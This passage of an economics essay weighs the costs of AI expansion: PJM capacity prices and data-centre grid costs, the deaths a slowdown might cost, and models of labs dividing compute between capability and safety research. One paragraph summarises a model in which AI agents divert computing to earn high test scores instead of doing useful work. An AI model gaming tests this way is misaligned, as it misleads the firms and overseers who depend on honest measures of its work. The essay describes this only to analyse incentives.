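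*An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), a New Jersey state report, shows the capacity price rising from $28.92 per megawatt per day for 2024–25 to $325.00 for 2028–29. Price caps prevented a larger increase. Data centres look less important in the full cost of wholesale power, which also includes electricity and transmission. They made up 9 per cent of that cost so far in 2026, according to an August article, *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs* (Howland, 2026).

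Much of the increase in capacity payments is a transfer. Suppose a grid pays $100 per megawatt per day for 100 gigawatts of capacity. Data centres add 5 gigawatts of demand, and the price rises to $250 for everybody. Other customers now pay $5.5bn more a year, which goes to the owners of existing power plants. The new capacity costs less than $0.5bn a year, and the data centres pay for it. The other customers have good reason to object, but the extra $5.5bn they pay doesn't measure wasted resources.

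Spending on new power lines is different, because it uses real resources that data centres may not pay for. Howland (2026), in *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*, reports that consumer advocates from five states complained in July that a federal order didn't settle who pays for the grid upgrades data centres need. If other customers pay for the upgrades, a data centre can look profitable to its owner even when it costs society more than it is worth.

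Customers also risk paying for power that nobody needs, because PJM buys capacity for data centres that developers have only planned. Maryland's consumer advocate warned that one such purchase could cost customers up to $562m (Azhar, 2026, *Maryland Consumer Advocate Challenges PJM Plan to Buy Power*). In November, Howland reported that the market monitor and state advocates wanted PJM to postpone its December auction until it had taken data centres out of the forecast (2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut*).

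PJM's own rules may be partly to blame for higher electricity bills. *Full of Cold Air* (Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) estimates that errors in PJM's planning model cost residents $12bn between 2025 and 2027, and identifies auction design and modelling as the main cause of higher bills. Data centres could still share responsibility, because badly designed auctions can turn a modest rise in demand into a very large rise in price.

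PJM has proposed a partial remedy, which federal regulators had not yet approved as of August. From June 2027, new data centres and other large users that didn't bring their own power supply would have to cut their electricity use when the grid was under strain, and PJM would stop buying capacity for them. Chilsen (2026), in *PJM enlists states in plan to hold Big Tech accountable*, welcomed the plan but warned that it relies on the states to protect other customers.

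Spread over four years, the $29.4bn comes to about $7bn a year, or 1 per cent of the $730bn that four hyperscalers planned to spend on capex in 2026. The data centres themselves bear some of that cost. Including other grids and pollution would raise the total, but the total would have to be many times larger to determine whether the AI build-out is excessive.

### What delay would cost

Slower progress harms outsiders too, because they may have to wait longer for new medicines and scientific discoveries. The $500bn in the break-even example is supposed to include those benefits, but it could easily be too low. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI eventually prevented 1 per cent of those deaths, a year's delay would mean 600,000 more deaths, a loss of $600bn at the $1m per life used above.

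We can also compare lives without putting a price on them. Saving 600,000 people is worth a rise of up to 0.0075 percentage points in the probability that all 8 billion die. If AI prevented a fifth of all deaths, the break-even rise would be 0.15 percentage points. Counting future generations would lower both figures.

Some of these benefits do not depend on how fast the frontier advances. Hospitals and laboratories could keep using existing models during a slowdown, and AI companies could run those models on computing they no longer needed for research. The loss is limited to what only the next models could do and what they would have helped researchers discover.

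Security is another reason to hurry. A country that slows down may fall behind a hostile government, or have weaker tools for finding software flaws before attackers do. Fear of a foreign rival might, for example, limit a joint slowdown to a year. In Gan's 75 per cent case, a one-year limit loses about 60 per cent of the safety gained from an unlimited common rule.

In the model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), slower development would make catastrophe more likely if safety knowledge didn't grow, because people would spend longer living with dangerous systems. The paper also cites work by Trammell and Aschenbrenner showing that faster technological progress can lower total risk when staying at the current level of technology is dangerous. These are good arguments against assuming that slower is always safer, but they don't justify the speed that competing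 labs choose.

### Too much spending or the wrong mix

Cutting research budgets is an inefficient way to make AI safer. In Gan's baseline, halving every lab's capability research lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 66 per cent. It delays the end of takeoff by only about four months, because the labs' computing power keeps growing.

Labs could instead keep their total spending the same and put more of it into safety. They probably do too little safety research now, because much of the benefit goes to others. One scenario in Gan's companion paper shifts computing power from serving customers to safety research, mostly early in the takeoff period, while capability research continues at its normal pace. This cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent in the milder case. Customers lose 11.5 per cent of the services they would have received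 during takeoff, but no new capability is delayed.

That calculation covers a single regulated lab. When Gan's three racing labs all have to raise safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of their computing, they respond by raising capability research from 50 to 75 per cent, leaving less for customers. The probability of catastrophe still falls, but only to 54 per cent. A common limit on speed would lower it to 4 per cent but cause several years' delay. Gan also criticises the White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, because it provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed.

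Changing the mix would involve large sums. OpenAI pledged in 2023 to spend 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured on alignment over four years, and Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2024 that at least a third of AI R&D budgets should go to safety and ethical use. A third of the five frontier labs' estimated $85bn R&D compute bill for 2026 would be about $28bn, while Gan's assumed starting share of 5 per cent would be about $4bn.

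The same issue arises for businesses that use AI. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models firms whose AI agents use some of their computing to earn high test scores instead of doing useful work. Diverting more computing raises the chance of a loss that hits the whole economy, but each firm ignores its own effect on that risk. In Pinter's numerical example, firms install 1.0 units of AI capacity when 0.86 would be best, and the last dollar they invest returns only about 70 cents to society.

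The result can reverse when the economy has two sectors, because expanding AI in one can make useful work in the other more valuable. Pinter also finds that spending more on checking the agents doesn't always help by itself, but moving a little money from new capacity to checking can make people better off.

A smaller budget could even worsen the balance between safety and speed. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but can also make it safer when there are few firms, because they can spend more on both safety and speed. A tax on all computing might then make firms cut the safety work that society most wants. Requiring firms to spend a set share of their resources on safety would avoid that, but auditors would have to tell safety research from capability research, which is often difficult because learning to control a model can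 also make it more useful.
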